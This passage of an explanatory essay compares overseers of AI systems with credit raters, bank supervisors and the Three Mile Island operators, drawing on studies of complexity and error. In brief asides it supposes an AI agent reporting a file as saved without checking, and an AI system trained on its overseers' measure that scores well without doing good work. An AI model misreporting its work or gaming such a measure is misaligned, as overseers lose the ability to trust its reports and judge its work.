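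Each student then bargained over the security with an anonymous partner. The experimenters set the values so that the buyer always valued it at least as much as the seller did, so a failed negotiation usually wasted money. Pairs captured 81% of the possible gains from trade after simple problems and 73% after complex ones. Complexity made almost no difference in periods with a single round of bargaining, but in periods with three rounds the figures were 84% and 73%.

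Mistakes explain only part of this, since even students who had found the right value bid more cautiously after complex problems. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the puzzles with a clue that might be wrong, but making the clue less reliable did not noticeably reduce trade. The researchers suspect that students feared their partner had solved a puzzle they could not, and the abstract of the published *Trading Complex Assets* gives the same explanation. The follow-up is not decisive, because trading with either reliable or unreliable clues resembled trading after complex problems, so perhaps a little doubt of any kind is enough to discourage trade.

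Buyers of mortgage bonds showed no such caution. They differed from the students in many ways, most notably in having AAA grades to reassure them. An expert's grade may remove the doubt that would otherwise protect a confused buyer.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

The students' puzzles were solvable with enough time. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011) argue in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a seller can give buyers a problem that no practical amount of computing will solve, even if the buyers have the right model and can see every contract.

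In their model, a bank holds many classes of mortgage. Some classes are lemons, which always default, and only the bank knows which ones they are. The bank packs the mortgages into many CDOs, each of which pays in full unless defaults exceed a threshold. For example, a CDO might hold 100 mortgages, with good mortgages defaulting half the time, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. If all 100 are good, about 50 will default, with a standard deviation of 5, so a CDO with a threshold of 65 has less than one chance in 1,000 of failing. If 30 are lemons, the expected number of defaults is 30 + 35 = 65, and the CDO fails almost half the time. The safety margins would absorb most of the lemons if they were spread evenly across all the CDOs, so the bank does best by concentrating them in a few.

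A buyer who can't recognise a lemon can still look for a suspicious pattern, in which a group of classes turns up in the same CDOs more often than chance would explain. If the classes are dots on one side of a page and the CDOs are dots on the other, with a line wherever a CDO contains a mortgage from a class, the group and its CDOs form a patch with unusually many lines, or a "dense subgraph". Checking every possible group is impractical, because a hundred classes contain about 5 × 10²⁰ different groups of 20, and a computer checking a billion a second would need some 17,000 years.

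The result assumes that no algorithm can reliably tell a random network from one with a planted dense patch in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Nobody has proved this. It is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because it requires typical cases to be hard as well as the worst ones.

Several assumptions of this kind fell in October 2026. An OpenAI model refuted the most important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. A buyer could translate the search for a dense patch into 3-SAT, so a fast enough method for 3-SAT would expose the trap. The new method is far too slow for this. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives its running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for a problem of size *n*, which is far above polynomial. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's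 claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect either. The assumed speed limits for two other problems, 3SUM and APSP, also fell that month (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). Computers could already solve both in polynomial time, so faster methods for them don't affect the dense subgraph assumption.

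The assumption therefore remains a conjecture, neither proved nor refuted. In November, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, still based an encryption scheme partly on the best-known related assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden group of dots that are all connected to each other. They note that nobody has shown that the version with two sides, the one that matters for CDOs, is at least as hard. The main evidence for that version is that it resists a broad family of algorithms called low-degree polynomials. The low-degree conjecture was a reason to treat such resistance as a sign of hardness in general, but this evidence may now be weaker, because *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites new work called *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false*.

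None of this explains what happened in 2008. Arora and colleagues remark that the agencies ran simple simulations that did not look for dense subgraphs, so sellers did not need to make their tampering undetectable. They also concede that historical data might never reveal such tampering. Their result is better read as a warning that more skill and full disclosure may not be enough when the seller chooses how to arrange the assets. Changing the product may work better, and they show that in their simple setting CDOs can be designed so that a seller cannot tamper with them.

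### Honest mistakes or paid ones?

A less flattering account of the analysts is that they could see the risk but were paid to overlook it. The bank that issues a security pays the agency that rates it, and in 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products, more than from corporate bonds.

Some of the raters clearly saw the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined the rating agencies and published internal emails, which Coval and colleagues quote. One analyst wrote that the firm's model missed "half" of a deal's risk, and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". A manager at the same agency hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired" before the house of cards fell.

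The evidence for error is at least as good. In March 2007 Fitch told an investor that its model assumed gently rising house prices and would break down completely if they fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. An agency knowingly hiding a defect would be unlikely to volunteer this. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), using simulations and the records of 279 CDOs, attribute part of the mispricing to poor models and scarce data. Investors and investment banks made the same mistake with their own money at risk. Investors bought complex deals at ordinary yields, and the banks were left holding hundreds of billions of dollars of low-quality assets when the market collapsed, though partly because they had not wanted to give up the high fees they were earning.

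The fee arrangement also applied to corporate bonds, whose ratings had a much better record. This suggests that fees alone did not ruin the ratings of structured products, and that the difficulty of rating these products also mattered. In 2005 a committee at the Bank for International Settlements concluded from the shared fee arrangement that structured products posed no special conflict of interest. The committee underestimated the conflict, given how much of the agencies' income came to depend on these products.

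The two explanations also reinforce each other. If an agency's errors were random, it would grade some deals too harshly and others too generously. An issuer who can rearrange a deal until it earns AAA will drop the versions graded too harshly and sell those graded too generously, so the grades that reach investors will be too generous even if every analyst is honest. The fees then give the agency little reason to look for the problem. An early version of the Ghent study, Valkanov and Ghent (2014), reported that agencies were more lenient on complex deals, which fits either explanation. The published abstract omits this finding.

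The simulations show that error alone could have caused most of the damage to the re-pooled securities, while the emails prove that at least a few people knew the ratings were too generous. This evidence doesn't establish how much of the excess generosity was error and how much was deliberate. Researchers could test this by giving the same deals, data and models to two groups of analysts, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Any generosity common to both groups would be error, and any difference between them would be the effect of who paid.

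## Bank capital rules from Basel I to Basel III

An international agreement of 2004 let banks use credit ratings to work out how much capital they needed, so the ratings mattered to bank supervisors as well as to investors. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses first. A bank with £100 of loans, £92 of deposits and £8 of capital can lose £8 on its loans before depositors are in danger. Regulators set a minimum because banks would otherwise tend to have too little. Schmitz, Posch and Steiner (2025) write in *Better EU banking regulation can fuel growth* that government guarantees and tax benefits for debt encourage banks to take more risk.

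A bank supervisor is in much the same position as someone who oversees an AI system. A large bank has too many loans to inspect one by one, so the supervisor relies on summary measures, based mostly on numbers the bank itself produces. More detailed rules should make those measures more accurate, but people may misapply the rules, and the added detail may not help even when they apply them correctly.

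### From four risk categories to banks' own models

The simplest measure of a bank's capital strength is the leverage ratio, its capital divided by its total assets. This ratio gives a government bond the same weight as a loan to a struggling restaurant. The risk-weighted capital ratio divides capital by assets after scaling each asset by its estimated risk.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, based its first accord (Basel I, 1988) on the risk-weighted ratio. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues explain in *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021) that Basel I sorted assets into four broad categories (some authors count five), with weights from 0% to 100%. Company loans had a weight of 100% and home mortgages 50%, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. A bank with £100 of each had £150 of risk-weighted assets and needed £12 of capital.

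Every mortgage had the same weight, whether the buyer had put down half the price or almost nothing. Critics worried that banks would keep the riskiest loans in each category, since these paid more and needed no extra capital. In 1996 the Committee began to let banks use their own models, and Basel II greatly expanded their use in 2004. Banks without suitable models used a standardised approach based on credit ratings. It required £1.60 of capital for every £100 lent to a company rated AA− or better, £8 for one rated around BBB, and £12 for one rated below BB−. If a company's rating was too generous, the rules therefore required too little capital against the loan.

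Other banks could use internal models, in three steps:

1. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades.
2. It estimates each grade's probability of default (PD), the share of borrowers who will fail to repay within a year.
3. A formula from the regulators converts the PD into a capital requirement that losses should exceed only once in a thousand years.

The core of the formula is the default rate in that very bad year:

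N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

Here N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R is the correlation between borrowers, which the rules put between 12% and 24%. A PD of 1% gives a bad-year default rate of 14%. If the bank loses 45% of each failed loan and the loans last two and a half years, the full formula requires £7.39 of capital per £100 lent. With a PD of 0.5% it requires £5.57, so a bank that halves its estimate cuts its requirement by about a quarter.

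Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, wrote in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* (2013) that the number of risk weights for a large bank had risen from five to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions. Basel III, which began in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, required more capital, narrowed the definition of capital, and added a leverage ratio and liquidity rules. It kept the models. The three accords are 30, 347 and 616 pages long, according to Georg and Colliard's slides *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (2024).

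Haldane doubted that the detail had made risk weights more accurate. Across 17 major international banks, the average risk weight fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. Either the banks held assets that were about half as risky, or they had become twice as good at managing risk, or they had found ways to get lower weights. The crisis makes the first two explanations hard to believe. Regulators also ran identical portfolios through different banks' models. Risk weights at British banks differed by a factor of three to five. For one trading portfolio, one bank's model gave a capital requirement of $1 where another's gave more than $1,000.

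Honest modellers can disagree about rare events, so not all of this was manipulation. But in a 2012 McKinsey survey that Haldane cites, 65% of firms were doing some form of "RWA optimisation", or working to reduce their measured risk-weighted assets. Regulators wrote these complicated rules with good intentions, and banks then profited from them, whereas in the strategic complexity of household investments, the seller designs the formula.

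### How one more rule affects accuracy

People can also get the calculation wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them. Colliard and Georg (2023), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, tested 118 master's students in finance at the business school HEC Paris, who had all taken an 18-hour course on financial regulation. Each student had to calculate a bank's risk-weighted assets from a simplified balance sheet and a short rulebook in the style of Basel I. After a practice round with feedback, they did nine rounds without it. The balance sheet stayed the same, but the rulebook changed each time. A program had generated 38 rulebooks at random, and the researchers had checked them for contradictions. Each correct answer earned a third of a bonus point, compared with 100 points for the final exam.

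The students gave 1,062 answers, and on average 68.6% were correct. They made no mistakes on the two easiest rulebooks, but only 37.5% of their answers on the hardest one were correct.

To find out what made a rulebook hard, Colliard and Georg treated it like a computer program. A rule is an instruction that assigns a weight, such as "if the asset is a claim on a bank in an OECD country, its weight is 20%". Longer rulebooks led to more mistakes, but length no longer seemed to matter after accounting for the number of rules. The average rulebook had 4.79 rules. At equal length, one more rule cut the estimated share of correct answers from 68.6% to 53.8%. The number of different concepts was more closely related to time, with each extra concept adding about 13 seconds to the average of 132 seconds for a correct answer.

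These figures come from the March 2023 draft and also appear in the January 2024 slides. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the paper in 2025, and the published estimates may differ.

The drop is larger than random slips would produce. Suppose a student applies each rule correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, so that the chance of getting *n* rules right is *pⁿ*. Setting *p*^4.79 = 0.686 gives *p* = 0.924, or about one slip in every 13 rules. One more rule should reduce the share of correct answers from 68.6% to 0.686 × 0.924, or about 63%, a fall of about 5 percentage points. The estimated fall is almost three times as large. To match it, students would have to get the extra rule wrong 22% of the time.

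Interaction between rules explains the gap better than differences between students. Students must decide which rule covers which asset, and going from five rules to six raises the number of pairs they might confuse from 10 to 15. Differences between students can't explain the gap, because they should make the fall smaller than the simple calculation predicts. Careless students mostly fail on short rulebooks already, so those who still have everything right are less likely than average to slip on the next rule.

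Part of the gap may still be a statistical artefact. Adding a rule without adding words packs more instructions into the same text, which could make each one harder to read. Rulebooks with more rules also tended to be longer, so the two effects are hard to separate precisely. The simple calculation also treats every rulebook as if it had the average number of rules. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its exact size.

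Real supervisors have more time than these students, as well as software and colleagues. Unlike the students, they may also hide their confusion to protect their reputations. Colliard and Georg cite a theoretical model by Hakenes and Schnabel (2012) in which some regulators can't follow complicated arguments and rubber-stamp the industry's claims so that nobody finds out.

Evidence from banks also suggests that the number of rules matters more than length. The 2025 version of the study uses a survey by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, that asked banks which rules cost them most. HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (2026) reports that the number of rules accounted for 89% of what drove the differences in compliance costs, and length for almost nothing. The number of rules mattered more for large and medium-sized banks, and the range of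 concepts mattered more for small ones. Small banks are exempt from many reporting duties but still have to work out what the rules mean.

The survey measures costs rather than mistakes, and banks have a reason to exaggerate costs. But they have no obvious reason to exaggerate more for regulations with many rules than for long ones, so the comparison is probably sound. The EBA estimates that reporting to supervisors costs European banks €19.6 billion, about 5% of their operating expenses. When the EBA began studying these costs, it hoped to cut them by 10% to 20%, at least for small and simple banks (EBA 2020).

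Complexity can also stop people from using rules that would benefit them. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, Zwick (2021) found that only 37% of eligible American companies claimed a tax refund for their losses. Small firms claimed more often when they had a sophisticated tax preparer, which suggests that many of the others had reason to claim but lacked the expertise. The companies that didn't claim gave up their own money, a larger stake than the students' few bonus points.

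### The case for simple rules

In August 2012 Haldane and his colleague Vasileios Madouros presented a paper, *The dog and the frisbee*, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. The Bank of England's summary of the paper, *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), gives three objections to complex rules: they require people to collect and process a great deal of information, rely on models that fit past data too closely to predict well, and lead people to focus on complying with the rules.

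Haldane and Madouros found that the leverage ratio and measures based on banks' market value would have predicted the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios or combinations of many indicators. They argued that regulators should not respond to a complex financial system with complex rules. They proposed giving the leverage ratio equal standing with risk-weighted ratios, relying less on internal models, and having more experienced supervisors work from a smaller rulebook. They also suggested charging banks for the complexity they add to the system.

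The following year, Haldane listed eight studies, including this one, and concluded that the leverage ratio predicted bank failure at least as well as risk-weighted ratios and usually better. He conceded that no measure of capital predicted failure very well.

### When complex models win

A simple measure can do better than a complex one even if nobody makes a mistake or manipulates anything. Aikman and colleagues, who include psychologists as well as economists, explain this by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

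prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over many samples of data. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is error that no model can remove. A flexible model has low bias, but when data are scarce it also fits random variation in its sample, so its variance is high. In one example, the true pattern was a cubic curve based on London's daily temperatures, and the models were fitted to 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve, though too simple to match the pattern, predicted it better than a very flexible curve of degree 10. Aikman and colleagues also cite a study of investors choosing among 25 assets, in which complex methods did better than splitting the money equally only when they had more than 250 years of data.

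They then simulated bank capital. Using Moody's records of corporate bond defaults from 1920 to 2011, they built 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 periods long, and gave an imaginary bank a portfolio of company loans like those of large British banks. Under the internal-model approach, the bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, the shortest period that the rules allowed. The table shows how often losses exceeded the required capital, which under the formula should happen 0.1% of the time:

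| Loans | Internal model | Basel I | Standardised approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated BB | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rated B | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Rated CCC to C | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |
| Whole portfolio | 1% | 0% | 0% |

For the whole portfolio, the internal model failed ten times as often as intended. After a few calm years, the estimated default rate and required capital both fall, so the next wave of defaults hits the bank when it has the least capital. Fixed weights avoid this problem. The internal model also required only two-thirds as much capital on average as the standardised approach, which partly explains its failures. But the standardised approach still did better when its weights were scaled to require the same average capital.

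The internal model performed clearly better than the simpler approaches on the riskiest loans. Basel I's weight of 100% is far too low for companies close to failure, and even five years of data are enough to show that they default often. For these loans, the internal model required two to three times as much capital as the simpler approaches. In general, complex models did well when they had plenty of data and when defaults came steadily rather than in rare bursts. About 20 years of data brought the failure rate for an average portfolio down to the intended 0.1%, although using such old data could be a drawback if the economy changes.

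A simple limit helped even more. When the researchers stopped each estimated default rate from falling below half its historical average, losses on loans rated AA to B never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardised approach. This supports adding a crude floor to the model rather than abandoning it. However, the simulations leave out banks' own behaviour. Internal models would look worse if banks understated default rates, and fixed weights would look worse if banks sought out the riskiest loans within a category.

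### Four questions about a bank

Aikman and colleagues also looked at real failures. Their data cover 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all the world's banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, apart from those in China. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed, including many that governments rescued. For each measure, the researchers found the threshold that best separated the failures from the survivors:

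| Measure at the end of 2006 | Sign of trouble | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | Below 4.15% | About 40 points |
| Loans divided by deposits | Above 1.42 | About 34 points |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | Below 8.72% | About 22 points |
| Net stable funding ratio | Below 1.02 | About 14 points |

The net stable funding ratio compares a bank's reliable funding with the amount its assets require, and calculating it takes many weights. Even the leverage ratio fell far short of a perfect score of 100 points. It caught 74% of the failures but wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. Those rates look tolerable because more than a third of the banks failed. If only 2% of banks were about to fail, the same rates would make 96% of the flags false.

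The risk-weighted ratios in these data used Basel I's few risk categories, so their weak performance is evidence against those weights but not a direct test of the complicated internal models that came later.

Supervisors can also combine measures in a simple way. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which an early answer can settle the matter. Doctors have used one with three questions to decide which patients with chest pain need intensive care, and it can outperform a statistical model that uses all the available information. For banks, Aikman and colleagues proposed four questions:

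1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, raise a red flag.
2. If not, is the bank's market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, raise a red flag.
3. If not, does the bank have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which comes mainly from financial institutions and markets? If so, give it a green flag.
4. If not, are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If so, give it a green flag, and otherwise a red one.

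The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed a rescue, gets a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was only 1.7%. Its other figures looked healthy and might have offset the low ratio in a method that weighed everything together. The American bank Wachovia gets a green flag at the last question, although its subprime loans were about to ruin it.

The tree caught 82% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 50%. The difference between those rates was slightly worse than for the leverage ratio alone, so the tree is the better choice only for a supervisor who cares more about missed failures than about false alarms. Trees and standard statistical models performed about equally well on banks outside the sample used to build them. The tree's main advantage is that supervisors can follow it by hand and tell a bank's managers why it flagged the bank.

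### Three measures and Goodhart's law

Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, made a stronger case for using several measures. They studied 76 large banks and flagged any that fell below a threshold for the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio or the net stable funding ratio. For each target hit rate, they searched for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms.

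At hit rates below 80%, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three together. At higher hit rates, the combination gave fewer false alarms than any single measure. Buckmann and colleagues argue that the higher range matters most, since a large bank's failure costs society far more than unnecessary scrutiny of a sound bank. The combination also needed less demanding thresholds to catch 85% of the failures:

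| Measure | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

Because banks fail for different reasons, a supervisor who uses one measure can catch the last few failures only by setting a threshold so strict that it also flags many sound banks. A supervisor with three measures can use each for the weakness it detects best. The results broadly held with data from 2005. They are evidence against relying on a single number, but they don't support using hundreds of thousands of risk weights. Three thresholds fit on an index card, although two of the measures take some work to calculate.

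The risk-weighted ratio was the worst predictor of the three and the only one that regulators generally enforced before the crisis. Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", may explain this. A bank that must meet a risk-weighted minimum has a reason to look for assets whose official weight is low for their true risk. Its ratio then stays healthy while its risk grows. Banks had no similar reason to disguise leverage where regulators ignored it. The designers of French structured products similarly moved complexity into features that the legal limit did not count.

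North America provides a partial test, because regulators there limited leverage as well. Among North American banks the ranking reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. Aikman and colleagues also found that the leverage ratio worked less well for American banks. These results only partly fit Goodhart's law, because regulators in North America enforced the risk-weighted ratio too. The law more easily explains why the leverage ratio lost its advantage than why the risk-weighted ratio predicted better. Buckmann and colleagues note that banks in the two regions may simply have faced different risks. Even so, the two capital ratios together predicted failure better than the best single measure.

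The benefit of combining them is easy to see from the most that a bank with £8 of capital can lend. The table uses Basel II's standardised weights and, for illustration, a minimum leverage ratio of 4%:

| Rule in force | Loans rated AAA (weight 20%) | Loans rated below BB− (weight 150%) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted ratio of at least 8% | £500 | £67 |
| Leverage ratio of at least 4% | £200 | £200 |
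| Both | £200 | £67 |

Under the risk-weighted rule alone, the bank can lend £500 to companies with top ratings, and a 1.6% loss would wipe out its capital. Under the leverage rule alone, it can put £200 into the riskiest loans. With both rules in force, it can do neither. The evidence that banks respond to a leverage rule by taking more risk is weaker than one might expect. Haldane cites a study of about 100 American bank holding companies after regulators introduced such a rule in 1981. The banks became riskier on average, but the ones the rule constrained behaved no differently from the rest.

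The same problem can arise when developers train an AI system on the measure that overseers use to judge it. Overseers could use several measures and keep some of them out of training, which would make it harder for a system to score well without doing good work.

### Simplification in the UK and the EU

Current reforms aim at cheaper lending and economic growth as much as at better judgement. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets in December 2025. This changes how much capital banks need but does not simplify the rules. Two of the 13 percentage points exist only to cover gaps and shortcomings in how banks measure risk.

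Other British changes do reduce complexity. A "Strong and Simple" framework makes the rules for small lenders more proportionate, and the Bank now runs its main stress test every two years instead of every year. The Committee is considering replacing several layers of extra capital with a single layer that regulators could release in bad times. The final part of Basel III, known in Britain as Basel 3.1, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It includes a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement, a cruder version of the limit that worked well in the simulations.

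The leverage ratio may become looser. Average risk weights at British banks have fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016, and the leverage ratio is now the tightest capital requirement for three of the seven major banks. The Committee attributes the fall to changes in what banks own and how risky it is, and plans to review how the leverage ratio works in practice. Haldane saw an earlier and larger fall in risk weights as a sign of manipulation. The leverage ratio may be too strict if banks' assets really are safer, but it is working as intended if banks have found lower weights for the same risks. Regulators could help settle which explanation is right by running identical portfolios through the banks' models again, as they did after the crisis.

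The EU is at an earlier stage. In June, European regulators rejected the industry's calls for major changes to capital requirements (PYMNTS, *Banking Sector Unhappy With EU Updates to Capital Regulations*, 2026). On 10 September, the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, announced a legislative package for the first quarter of 2027 that would simplify bank rules and adapt international standards to the European economy (Alves, *Bruxelas prepara pacote legislativo para simplificar regulação bancária*, 2026). Wilkes warns in *EU's plan to get competitive faces big legislative hurdles* (2026) that the package is large, controversial and perhaps too shapeless to produce results quickly.

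Casellina, Castrén and colleagues (2026) examined 87 of the largest European banks and found that most are closest to the limits set by a combination of the risk-weighted capital requirement and the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to survive a short run. Dropping the leverage ratio would therefore probably free up little lending at most of these banks, while removing their main protection against errors in risk weights.

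Schmitz and colleagues think bank rules are complex mainly because banks' incentives conflict with financial stability. If so, complexity will tend to return after any reform, as regulators respond to each new way banks find around the rules. Colliard and Georg's results suggest judging the European package by how many rules and concepts it removes, since a shorter text with the same obligations would save banks very little.

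## The Three Mile Island accident and the redesign of control rooms

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made their most damaging decision about four and a half minutes after the first alarm. Part of the reactor core later melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects.

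Automatic systems ran most of the plant. Like overseers of AI, the control room operators watched the displays and could override the automation.

### What the operators saw

In this type of reactor, pumps push water through the core to carry away its heat, and high pressure keeps the water from boiling. The hot water then passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high.

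Four men handled the start of the accident: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust.

| Time from first fault | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Pumps feeding the steam generators stop | First alarm, then about 100 within minutes |
| 8 seconds | Reactor shuts down, with the relief valve open as designed | All normal so far |
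| 13 seconds | Relief valve should close but sticks open | A light suggests that it has closed |
| 14 seconds | Backup pumps start, but closed valves block their water | An operator sees the pumps running and misses two warning lights, one of them under a maintenance tag |
| 2 minutes | Pressure drops sharply and emergency cooling starts automatically | The pressuriser gauge shows the water level rising |
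| 4½ minutes | Emergency cooling falls to less than a tenth of its flow | Frederick turns off one pump and throttles the other |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts turning to steam | The level rises further, and the crew drains water out |
| 8 minutes | Water reaches the steam generators | Faust finds the closed valves and opens them |

In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of its total, through the relief valve and the pipe the crew was using to drain water. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps had been adding about 1,000 gallons a minute before Frederick cut them to less than 100, so his decision turned a gain of water into a loss. The President's Commission investigating the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had left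 those pumps on.

At 4:11 a.m. another alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the reactor building, and Frederick soon learned that it was more than six feet deep. Around 5 a.m. the main cooling pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and had turned off all four by 5:41. Someone closed a backup valve on the leaking line at 6:22, after 2 hours and 22 minutes, but the crew didn't restore full emergency cooling for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

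### Why a trained crew held to the wrong diagnosis

The relief valve had also stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had responded by installing the light. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve. Nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position, so the light that was meant to reveal it was misleading. An AI agent's message that it has saved a file has the same weakness if the agent issued the save command but didn't check the result.

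The level gauge misled the crew even more. The operators had no gauge for the water in the reactor itself, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser. Normally that works, because a leak lowers both the level and the pressure. But this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into it, so the gauge rose while the reactor was emptying.

The operators had also learned never to let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Frederick told the Commission he thought "we were soon going to have a solid system". Given that belief, cutting the emergency cooling was the right response, and each further rise in the gauge reading seemed to confirm it.

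The falling pressure didn't fit, and George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, couldn't see why either when he arrived at about 4:45. He was baffled to find the level high and the pressure low. "They have always performed consistently," he told the Commission of the two readings.

The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve should have shown the crew that the valve was open, but a slow leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another required the crew to close the backup valve at 130°F. A check at 130°F therefore had a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of about 100%, which made it useless. When the temperature rose as high as 285°F, Zewe attributed it to heat left over from the valve's normal opening. The flood of alarms also obscured the important signals, and Faust recalled wanting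 to throw the alarm panel away.

Another crew had already made the same mistake, which suggests that the four individuals at Three Mile Island were not solely to blame. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there also turned off the emergency cooling. A member of that crew explains in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that they did so because "we were told to do it that way". They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which had been running at only 9% power, was undamaged. In early 1978 an engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, but the warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

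Automation bias explains only part of the accident. The crew trusted the light despite contrary evidence, but they also overrode an automatic cooling system that was working correctly, much as the human reply in Austin set a correctly stopped car moving again. Teaching operators to be more sceptical of automation in general could have made them even quicker to turn off the pumps.

### Procedures that start from symptoms

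*Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, attributes the accident to equipment failure and the operators' inability to understand the reactor's condition. Many of the changes that followed dealt with the operators' lack of understanding.

Each of the old emergency procedures covered a particular fault, such as a leak or a loss of power. Operators had to diagnose the fault before they knew which procedure to open, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from the instrument readings instead. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes a widely used set developed by owners of Westinghouse reactors. After any emergency shutdown, the crew opens the same procedure, checks that the safety systems are working, and answers a series of questions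 about the readings. Depending on the answers, the crew moves to a procedure for a particular fault or to one that restores a basic function, such as cooling, whatever the cause.

These procedures also restrict the action that did the most harm in 1979. A crew may stop emergency cooling only if several conditions hold, including that the reactor's pressure is stable or rising. It must restart the cooling if the water gets too close to boiling. The pressure at Three Mile Island was falling when Frederick moved to stop the emergency cooling pumps, so under this rule he would have had to leave them running even if he still believed the system was too full.

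### A display, an adviser and a simulator

The NRC also required a display of five essential safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, cooling of the core, the soundness of the cooling system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. Five items form only 10 pairs that might interact, compared with 4,950 pairs for 100 alarms. An operator can monitor the five functions without knowing which of several hundred components has failed.

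A summary display still depends on the instruments that feed it. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes a simulated accident in which one backup pump appeared to be supplying the steam generators, but a wrongly positioned valve diverted all its water. The display for the heat-removal function didn't turn red because it counted the pump's measured flow as water reaching the steam generators. Crews had to notice that the steam generators were drying out.

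From 1980 the NRC required each shift to have a technical adviser, someone with an engineering education who would stand back from the controls and think about what the plant was doing. The early hours at Three Mile Island show why this might help. By one account, the crew closed the backup valve after a supervisor from the next shift suggested it. Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's representative, also recalled asking about the valve by telephone. Frederick also gave another explanation, that the crew had run out of other ideas.

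An adviser adds more when their mistakes are independent of the crew's. Suppose the crew and the adviser would each misdiagnose a fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong 12% of the time (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). Two people with the same training who look at the same misleading light will tend to make the same mistake. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to give the adviser's job to a senior operator with a suitable degree, which removed the need for a separate post but probably made the adviser less independent.

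Simulator training changed as well. Before the accident, the manufacturer's simulator couldn't show the water level rising while the pressure fell, so operators had never practised with the pattern they later misread. Federal rules from 1987 pushed plants towards simulators that reproduce their own control rooms. Practice helps most with faults trainers have anticipated, and it can also ingrain the wrong lesson, as it did with the fear of "going solid".

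### Plants that need no quick decisions

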